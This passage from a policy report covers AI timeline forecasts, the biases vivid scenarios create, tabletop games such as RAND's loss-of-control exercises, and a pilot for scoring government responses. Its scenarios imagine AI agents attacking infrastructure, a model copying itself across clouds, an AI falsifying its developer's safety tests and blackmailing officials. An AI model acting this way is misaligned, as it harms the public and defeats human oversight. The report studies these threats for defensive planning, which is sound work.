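Critics had noticed the general problem before AI became prominent in the register. Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the UK was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. A member of the House of Lords committee on risk planning complained of a bias against unlikely but severe risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

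### What experts forecast

Anyone estimating the probability of superintelligence has to start with forecasts of AGI, because far more people have made them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of AI researchers that received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents gave a median 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

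Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The same review finds that forecasts from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from the computing power used to train AI, now centre on the 2030s.

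The forecasting site Metaculus has collected nearly 2,000 forecasts of AGI. As of February 2026, they averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median forecast was once 50 years away.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
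| Grace and colleagues, 2023, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a long Turing test and building a model car with a robot | 2033 |

The two middle rows come from the same survey but differ by 69 years. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the word "occupation" brings to mind rather than from a real difference in the technology. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the survey's warning that such framing effects make even the combined answers unreliable.

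An AI that outperformed every scientist and lawyer but could not control a robot would not meet the Metaculus definition, so the Metaculus forecast may be too late for a planner worried about cognitive work. It may be too early for one worried about superintelligence, because a system could pass all four tests without exceeding the best humans at most things.

A planner should also consider the chance that AGI arrives before the median year. The corps of AI inspectors that takes four years to train would be ready at the end of 2030 if training started in December 2026. If the Metaculus forecasters are right, there is at least a one in four chance that AGI arrives before then, which matters more to the decision than whether the median is 2033 or 2035. Even the respondents whose median was 2047 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than humans by 2027.

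### The expert panel

The most systematic recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Experts expect AI to have large effects by 2040, but the great majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

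About half of the variation in the experts' answers comes from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single average doesn't separate the two. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had said 50%. When the experts disagree like this, an official should find out what they disagree about, because one may know something the other doesn't. When both say 50%, asking more experts of the same kind won't help much, so the official has to wait for evidence or prepare for both outcomes.

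The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked its panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of that year, pick each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record the exchange. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought a quarter of colleagues would call it rapid, would have answered 25% while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

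Forecasters' records on AI are also mixed. According to Convergence Analysis, Metaculus forecasts on one set of yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207, slightly better than guessing. The score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction, but their views barely changed.

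### AI 2027 and its record

AI 2027 is the best-known attempt to put dates on the whole path to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the story, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses them to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. China steals one of its models in February 2027, and a month later OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human. Superintelligence follows by December 2027. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow AI development and keep control.

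Early in 2026, a self-assessment of the story's predictions for 2025 found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged most of the other predictions to be on track. The story reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months, until spring 2029. The true delay could be longer, because in the story AI speeds up its own development, so a slow start also postpones the acceleration.

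Outside evidence is mixed. Naam's comparison with company data counts against the project's chart of task lengths. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before fits the story much better. The story has AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, though the two figures measure different things.

The title also suggests more confidence in 2027 than the authors had, since they regarded that year as a plausible fast case. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out, and in November 2025 he gave it as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By July 2026, in Plan A, the authors had moved the default arrival of superintelligence to 2030.

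A good score on the early steps should raise confidence in the last step more if people who doubted the last step also thought the early ones were unlikely. Suppose a reader gives the fast story a 20% chance and a slow alternative 80%. If the fast story implied a 90% chance of better coding agents in 2025 and the slow one implied 80%, seeing those agents raises the probability of the fast story only to 22%. If the slow one had implied only 20%, the same observation would raise it to 53%.

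Better coding agents in 2025 seem to have given little evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030 or later. Epoch AI compared people who expected it by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups predicted 2025's benchmark results about equally well. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks measure little of what matters. Evidence that separates the two groups would have to be about something they disagree on, such as whether AI can choose a good research direction without help.

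### How imagining a future changes judgement

In work published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team having a good season.

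Imagining can affect behaviour too. In a study published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter visited homeowners in Arizona before cable television arrived there. They described the service's benefits to some and asked others to picture themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

The effect can also reverse. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. The effect seems to depend on how easily people can imagine the outcome. A story about superintelligence with named companies and monthly dates may therefore make it seem too likely, while a bare definition that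 nobody can picture may make it seem too unlikely.

The strongest evidence that detail misleads professionals comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the invasion and the break. Yet the geometric mean estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and break together, and 0.14% for the break alone.

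A sudden break in relations is hard to picture, but it seems natural once Soviet tanks enter Poland, because the invasion supplies a cause. People judge a story's probability by how coherent it is, although each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks of its own method. It warns that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead the writer to overestimate how likely it is, and that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of. It adds that writing that something happens next "with 38% probability" would be awkward.

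In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effects of AI stories in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Nordmann's fear that speculation uses up the attention that current technology needs, though reading a headline is a much smaller exposure than reading a 70-page story or taking part in a day-long exercise.

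### Several scenarios at once

Showing people several futures may not cancel the bias, as planners often hope it will. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes experiments that tested this on political experts. One concerned Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Experts gave probabilities for broad outcomes, worked through detailed stories of how each might come about, then gave probabilities again. Every story made its own outcome seem more likely, and the totals rose well above 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their figures the most, probably because they found it easier to see how each future could happen. The exercise did not make their forecasts more accurate.

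An easy partial remedy is to require people to adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100%, including a line for "none of these".

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied decisions instead of forecasts. In three field experiments, experts in freight transport judged long-range infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. They judged an investment more favorably after seeing a scenario in which it did well, and less favorably after one in which it did badly. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options, such as investments they could adapt later.

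Together, the two sets of results suggest that planners can use varied scenarios to choose robust measures, but should not ask people who have just worked through the scenarios how likely each one is. Officials who need probabilities should collect them beforehand or from other people.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story about superintelligence has five steps, and each has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened:

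| Step | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the coding at one company | 70% |
| They then make its research several times faster | 49% |
| The faster research leads to superintelligence by 2032 | 34% |
| The system has goals its developers did not intend | 24% |
| Nobody notices until it controls critical systems | 17% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all of them happen is only about one in six. A reader who finds every page convincing will tend to estimate that chance at closer to 70%.

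The multiplication gives the chance of this particular route, but other routes may lead to the same ending. Two companies might share the breakthrough, or a government might make it. If the ending still has a 20% chance when this route fails, its total probability is 17% plus 20% of the remaining 83%, or about 33%. A planner who only needs to know whether hospitals may face a hostile AI should use that higher number.

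Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about even odds and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won. One flaw was that the stages were linked, because a candidate who survives the first is probably stronger than people thought. If the first stage has even odds and each later one 80%, the total is 16% instead of 2%. Splitting an outcome into enough stages can make it look unlikely, so forecasters have to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

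### Rules for reporting

Every vivid story should have a probability beside it, for an event that someone could check. Giving two probabilities, one for the outcome by any route and one for the story as written, makes a minister less likely to confuse them. An official might write, with invented figures, that AI has a 5–35% chance of outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. If Take-Off then needs four further developments, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of between 0.3% and 2%.

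The report should say who made the forecast, when, and in answer to what question. "Experts expect AGI by 2047" leaves out that the experts answered in 2023, before most of the progress that METR later measured. Repeating a question word for word shows whether opinion has changed, since new wording can also change the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes repeating a question that the panel first answered in 2025.

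Ranges are better than single estimates because officials can test whether the decision changes within the range. The $100 million plan had a break-even probability of 0.2%. If the AI, once it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and the plan has a 20% chance of preventing it, the plan is worthwhile when the chance of arrival exceeds 10%. A range of 5–35% includes that threshold, so better forecasts would be worth paying for. If the range were 15–35%, the plan would be worthwhile throughout, and the government could start work without settling the date.

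A defensible probability needs a base rate, a model that has made successful predictions, or forecasters with a record on similar questions. The chance that a superintelligence would accept being switched off has none of these. In such cases, an official should leave the number out, explain why, and state how likely the event would have to be for the plan to be worthwhile, so that readers can judge whether it is plausibly that likely. The risk should stay on the main list with its likelihood blank. Under the older British rules, officials put risks they could not assess on a separate list for later review, and those risks had no claim on anyone's budget.

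## Rehearsing decisions in games

A government can find out whether it is ready for a crisis without knowing how likely the crisis is. One way is a tabletop game, in which officials and experts receive news of an imaginary emergency and decide together how to respond. RAND has run hundreds of these games about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### The Day After method

RAND calls its method "The Day After" because the organisers present the crisis as something that has already happened. Players can't spend the session arguing about whether an AI could cause a disaster. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the steps:

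1. The organisers write a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and leave the rest of the world much as it is today, so players can't assume that someone has fixed a present weakness.
2. They invite ten to 16 people, who need no preparation. In many games the players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.
3. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and answers questions. The players discuss their aims and options and agree on advice for the president.
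4. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. They then look back at their first advice, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.
5. A notetaker records the questions on which the decisions turned, the response capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they lacked.
6. Analysts compare the notes from several games and publish the points that recur.

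A game lasts two hours, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. According to Girven, one of the organisers, the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is an average of 13 or 14 players a game.

### Losing control of an AI

RAND has published a report on loss of control that draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula, and the rest were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, AGI advances faster than governments can respond, and players have to plan for both the immediate emergency and the longer term. The report collects the response capabilities, plans and other preparations that players thought necessary.

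Robot Insurgency, an earlier scenario on the same danger, shows in detail what players do and what they find missing. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, taken over factories and given no sign of their goals.

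Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had a single official among its 12 players, while another had 11 officials and no analysts.

All four groups got stuck on who had launched the attack. If China had, players wanted to treat it as an act of war and mobilise forces to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI had, they wanted China's help within hours to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Players also found other gaps:

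- They didn't know which robots and control systems were most at risk, or how the government could switch off only those. Private companies own the systems, and many of them came from abroad.
- They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.
- They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model and thought they might need the AI companies to do it.
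- They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for talking about a rogue AI.
- Two groups wanted plans for addressing the public but couldn't agree what to ask of people. Some players would have had civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Players identified some no-regret measures, which they would take no matter who was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

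*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes Day After games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has backed, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also could not check the model's risks themselves and had to rely on what the developer told them.

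Unclear responsibility is a recurring problem in games with very different plots. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China stirs up American anger about AI, and recommends naming clear leads for campaigns that cross state borders. In 1995 RAND ran a Day After game about cyberwar six times for a Pentagon board. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic Information Warfare* that players widely agreed the first step was to put someone in the president's office in charge.

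The gap in authority may be real and persistent, but the format of the games also tends to draw attention to it. People who play the heads of a dozen agencies and have two hours to agree on one answer will soon notice that none of them can overrule the others.

The same games may appear in more than one report, so a count of how often a finding recurs could include some games twice. The loss-of-control report and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which is largely about jobs and public finances, each cover 26 games, and both include the Business and Civil Society scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, some of which probably used the European Energy scenario. The three totals add up to 69, but the number of separate games is probably smaller.

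### A workshop in Ottawa

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

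Participants received a background paper in advance and discussed five futures for 2030. In one, AI stalls at about its present level. In another, AI falls short of AGI and mostly obeys its users, but society has become dangerously dependent on it. Superintelligence exists in the other three, where either two or more rivals each control one, a single actor controls the only one, or nobody controls it.

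The main recommendation was that governments start preparing now, including for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Others were to strengthen cyberdefences, limit the use of AI in areas such as nuclear launch, and build checks to stop one leader, company or country from using AI to seize power. The most far-reaching was to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

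The organisers had picked futures that would bring out neglected risks, and three of the five contained superintelligence, so a call to prepare for it was almost inevitable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also drew their main messages partly from published literature. The appendix, which summarises the discussion, is a better guide to what the officials themselves thought. The workshop's rules keep speakers anonymous, which makes it easier for an intelligence officer to admit a weakness, but readers can't tell whether the person describing a gap was responsible for it.

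### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. The teams race to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On every turn, each team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects, some in secret. A facilitator then works out what happens when all the choices take effect at once.

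Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or more than four and a half hours each. Most had 8 to 12 players, though five games at conferences had between 20 and 60. Several patterns recurred:

- Companies raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often left their own safety research until the end.
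- Teams stole each other's AI secrets in almost every game, and many broke promises in private that they had made in public.
- Companies sided with their own governments. Players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company often planned together as one team, although the facilitator had introduced them as two.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. In quite a few games, the bloc that had fallen behind attacked the leader.
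- Governments reacted late, and their policies were soon out of date.
- Agreements made in a hurry at the end often failed. The best outcomes followed years of building trust and a treaty with strict verification.

The designers set up the game to have companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so we can learn little about the real world from how often races occurred. The alliance between the two Chinese teams is more informative because no rule required it, though it may only reflect how the players imagined China.

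| | RAND on loss of control | Canadian workshop | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 26 | 1 | 43 |
| Usual number of people | 10–16 | About 30 | 8–12 |
| Length | Two hours | One day | Over four and a half hours |
| Task | Respond to a crisis | Discuss five futures | Compete as governments and companies |
| Main product | Lists of missing response capabilities and plans | Policy recommendations | Recurring patterns of behaviour |

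### What a game can and cannot establish

Games are useful for finding gaps because anyone can check afterwards whether a gap is real. If players can't say who may order a cloud company to disconnect a data centre, a government lawyer can look up the law. If someone has that power, the players just didn't know, which is likely enough when two-thirds of them are analysts. If no one does, one game was enough to find the problem, and there is no need to run 25 more. The same goes for two plans that need the same troops, or two ministries that each expect the other to warn hospitals.

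A game can't show how likely a crisis is, because its organisers decided that the crisis would happen. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators usually rolled dice at the end to settle whether things went well for humanity, so the share of games that ended in disaster depends heavily on the odds they chose.

The players' growing alarm is also no substitute for evidence. Molander and colleagues found in 1995 that people almost always came to see the threat as more serious during the game. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say they have themselves become significantly more afraid of a war over AI.

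Players' choices are also weak evidence of what real leaders would do. RAND tells players not to feel bound by how any actual office-holder behaves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that games push players towards action far more strongly than reality does. A real president can wait for more information, and faces more serious consequences for a mistake than a player does.

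### How the organisers affect the result

To recruit players for Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from other national security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own experts recommended. These players understood the scenario, but few of them ran the systems under attack. When players asked which infrastructure was most vulnerable, an engineer from an electricity company might have been able to answer part of the question.

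Players came to Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance, or were training to. The designers dropped teams that had no advanced AI research and no power to regulate it, because these teams rarely changed the outcome. The game can therefore show a Danish official how an AI race might look from outside, but not what Denmark could do about it.

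A game's findings can also come from its briefing. Players in Robot Insurgency said they needed to know who was behind the attack, which the organisers had withheld. The European officials faced an awkward conflict of interest because the organisers had made their government FlowGPT's sponsor. A reader can check for this by looking for each finding in the briefing. Players in one Robot Insurgency game made a point that clearly did not come from the briefing. They noticed that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government could not rely on them to coordinate its response.

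A summary that ranks points by how often they came up could easily omit one that was rarely raised. This is the main risk in using AI to combine notes from games, as RAND did for its report on the economy. Notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool merged the results, and people reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can quickly check a statement in the summary against the notes, but has to reread all the notes to find what is missing. A quicker way to check for omissions is for someone to read the notes from a few randomly chosen games and list the main points before seeing the AI's summary. If the summary lacks several of them, the analysts should redo it.

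Notes can also be one-sided before any AI processes them. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers focused on what players lacked, so the notes might barely mention an existing plan that worked well.

Funding mostly affects which games take place. RAND paid for the loss-of-control report out of income from its operations and gifts, including some from Founders Pledge, Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also fund other work on catastrophic risks. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. But donors who worry about losing control of AI will pay for games about that, and few people would pay for a game in which AI proves disappointing.

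### Comparison groups

War on the Rocks notes that wargames usually have few runs, many uncontrolled variables and inadequate control groups. Even perfect agreement among a few groups proves little. If only 47% of similar groups would ask for something, all four Robot Insurgency groups would still ask for it about one time in 20. For 26 groups to all agree that often, the share would have to be 89%. The number of players matters less than the number of groups, because people in one room influence each other.

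A better design would vary one thing and hold the rest constant. In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. Comparing the groups shows how that knowledge affected decisions in the game, but not how a real crisis would go.

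RAND could use the same design to test a remedy. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs of Robot Insurgency might be able to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could measure how much this ability helps by giving it to half the groups, chosen at random. Suppose 40% of groups without the ability agree on a response within the first hour, compared with 80% of groups with it. A little over 20 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. By October 2025, RAND had already run more games than this test would need, though it had spread them over nine scenarios.

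### Whether games change policy

A useful game leads to three things that an outsider can look for:

- A specific gap, such as "no minister can order a cloud company to disconnect a data centre". "Improve coordination" is too vague, because nobody could say when it was done.
- A named official who has to close the gap by a set date.
- A later check, ideally a second game with different players who face the same problem.

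The 1995 cyberwar games led to a recommendation for a single leader in the president's office. In May 1998 President Clinton created a national coordinator for infrastructure protection, based at the National Security Council. But a presidential commission set up after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had studied the same problem in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the games influenced his decision.

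The effect of Eligible Receiver, an exercise the Pentagon ran in June 1997, is easier to trace. NSA staff broke into military networks using publicly available tools, and the exercise showed that nobody was responsible for defending all the networks. A real intrusion in February 1998 exposed the same gap, and that December the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend them. Eligible Receiver was a live test of real systems, so its result was much harder to dismiss than that of a tabletop discussion.

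Rehearsals do not always lead to preparation. In October 2016, more than 900 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic that produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight. The exercise had found real gaps, but work on many of them had slipped behind other priorities.

No AI game has yet had a publicly documented effect like that of Eligible Receiver. The games have found gaps, some of them specific, but RAND mostly addresses its recommendations to policymakers in general, so no particular official has to act on them. A ministry that commissions its own game can avoid this by inviting the people who would have to close any gaps it finds and scheduling a second game before it runs the first.

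## Turning scenarios into preparations and triggers

Scenarios and games reveal more gaps than a government can close. Governments usually choose among them by ranking dangers by likelihood and harm, but for advanced AI the likelihoods are disputed or missing. Engineers who build sea defences have a similar problem, since nobody knows how far the sea will rise by 2100. They look for measures that work acceptably in many futures, and they decide in advance what evidence would make them change the plan.

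### Robust decision making

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a version of this approach called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They test it against many possible futures, often thousands that a computer generates by varying the assumptions. Then they look for features shared by the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to address that weakness and test it again.

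Suppose a ministry can either build a specialised unit for containing rogue AI systems or spend the money on offline backups and emergency drills. The table shows each plan's net benefit in three of GO-Science's futures, using invented figures in millions of dollars. A plan's regret in a future is the difference between its net benefit and that of the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
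|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment unit | −100 | −20 | 500 | 170 |
| Backups and drills | 40 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Backups now, unit later if needed | 30 | 140 | 420 | 80 |

Backups do best in every scenario except Take-Off, where they fall $300 million short of the best plan. To reduce that shortfall, the third plan spends $10 million on the unit's legal powers and designs. The ministry then builds the unit only if it sees a signpost, an observable development that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. This plan is always close to the best, though never the best itself, and the ministry can choose it without estimating how likely Take-Off is. But if the ministry misses the signpost, the plan brings only $190 million in Take-Off and its regret rises to $310 million, $10 million worse than buying backups alone.

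Some planners look informally for measures that would work across scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* draws on its own set of scenarios to recommend deeper technical expertise in government, policy processes that adapt faster, and foresight that pairs scenarios with quantified projections. These measures would probably help in every scenario, but they are so broad that they could hardly fail in any. A more demanding test needs measures specific enough that they could fail in some scenarios.

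### Scoring response capabilities

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is such a test. It covers four classes of threat, with three two-way axes for each:

| Threat | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI; the harm is tangible or not; the AI has repeatedly improved itself or not |
| Concentration of power | Someone intended the outcome or not; the actor had authority to use the AI this way or not; a person approved the decisive act or not |
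| Biological weapons | Intended or not; authorised or not; few or many actors |
| Cyberattacks | Intended or not; few or many actors; a person approved the act or not |

Three axes give eight combinations for each of the four classes, or 32 in all. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations have no scenario.

A response capability here is a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. The researchers list 65 of them. For each response capability in each scenario, raters go through three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

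- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?
- Effectiveness: from 1 (no better than doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis).
- Externalities: from 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who faced little of the danger).

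Raters write down their reasons before their scores. They also set the moment when the government would act, because cutting off an AI in the first hour is usually cheaper and more effective than in the third week. They choose the earliest moment when the action is needed, a government acting in good faith would agree to it, and it can still reach its target.

In this example, the response capability is the power to make any cloud company cut off a named customer within an hour. The capability, scenarios and ratings are all invented.

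| Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Counts as no-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to one cloud company | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Its copies run in 30 countries | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 | No |
| A faulty AI runs hospitals from the cloud | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 | No |
| An AI falsifies safety tests inside its developer | No | – | – | – | – | No |
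| Trading agents cause a market crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| An AI blackmails officials by email | Yes | No | No | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| An AI rents servers to attack the power grid | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Drones with AI on board ignore orders | No | – | – | – | – | No |

The no-regret rule counts scenarios where the response capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores at most 2 for externalities. This one qualifies in four of eight, so it scores 0.5. The same ratings can feed other rules:

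- Decisive-only requires a 3 for effectiveness and at most 2 for externalities, which gives 2 out of 8.
- Do-no-harm requires at least 2 for effectiveness and a 1 for externalities, which also gives 2 out of 8.
- Load-bearing requires that the response capability is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness, which gives 3 out of 8.
- Worst-case applies the load-bearing rule only to scenarios that threaten human existence. None of these eight does, so the score is 0.

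A measure with a score of 0.5 falls well short of "no regret" in the ordinary sense of being worth having in every scenario. The rule doesn't subtract for the hospital scenario, where using the power would do severe harm. That is fair if the government can leave the power unused, but in scenarios about concentration of power, the government's good judgement is in doubt. The rule also leaves out price. A $1 million change in the law and a $1 billion computing centre get the same score if their ratings match, so a planner still has to apply the break-even test.

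### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Rating all 65 in 28 scenarios would mean assessing 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgements on each. The team presents its results as an illustration of the method.

Mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or one scenario in 28, and containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, or nine in 28. Coordination helps a little in almost any crisis but rarely ends one, while cutting off the AI ends some crises and is irrelevant to many others.

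Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a full study, a government could act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. But some of the stability comes from the rules themselves, because all five require an effectiveness of at least 2 and use the same ratings. A mistaken rating would therefore affect all five. Comparing the rankings produced by two raters who disagree about a response capability would be a better test than comparing the five rules.

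Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work more than 99% of the time. Closing half the gaps might therefore achieve very little there, whereas in most of the biological scenarios each improvement helps on its own. All but one of the 13 capabilities mostly required preparation. The shortfall was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological weapons (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions could do more.

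The researchers draw two inexpensive recommendations from this. They recommend that the government name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check now whether it has working relationships with the AI companies and allies it would need. RAND's games pointed to the same gap in authority, though the two findings are not fully independent because the pilot drew on RAND's work. The pilot shows which response capabilities a government should have, but it gives no triggers for when to pay for the expensive ones.

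### How early a signpost must be

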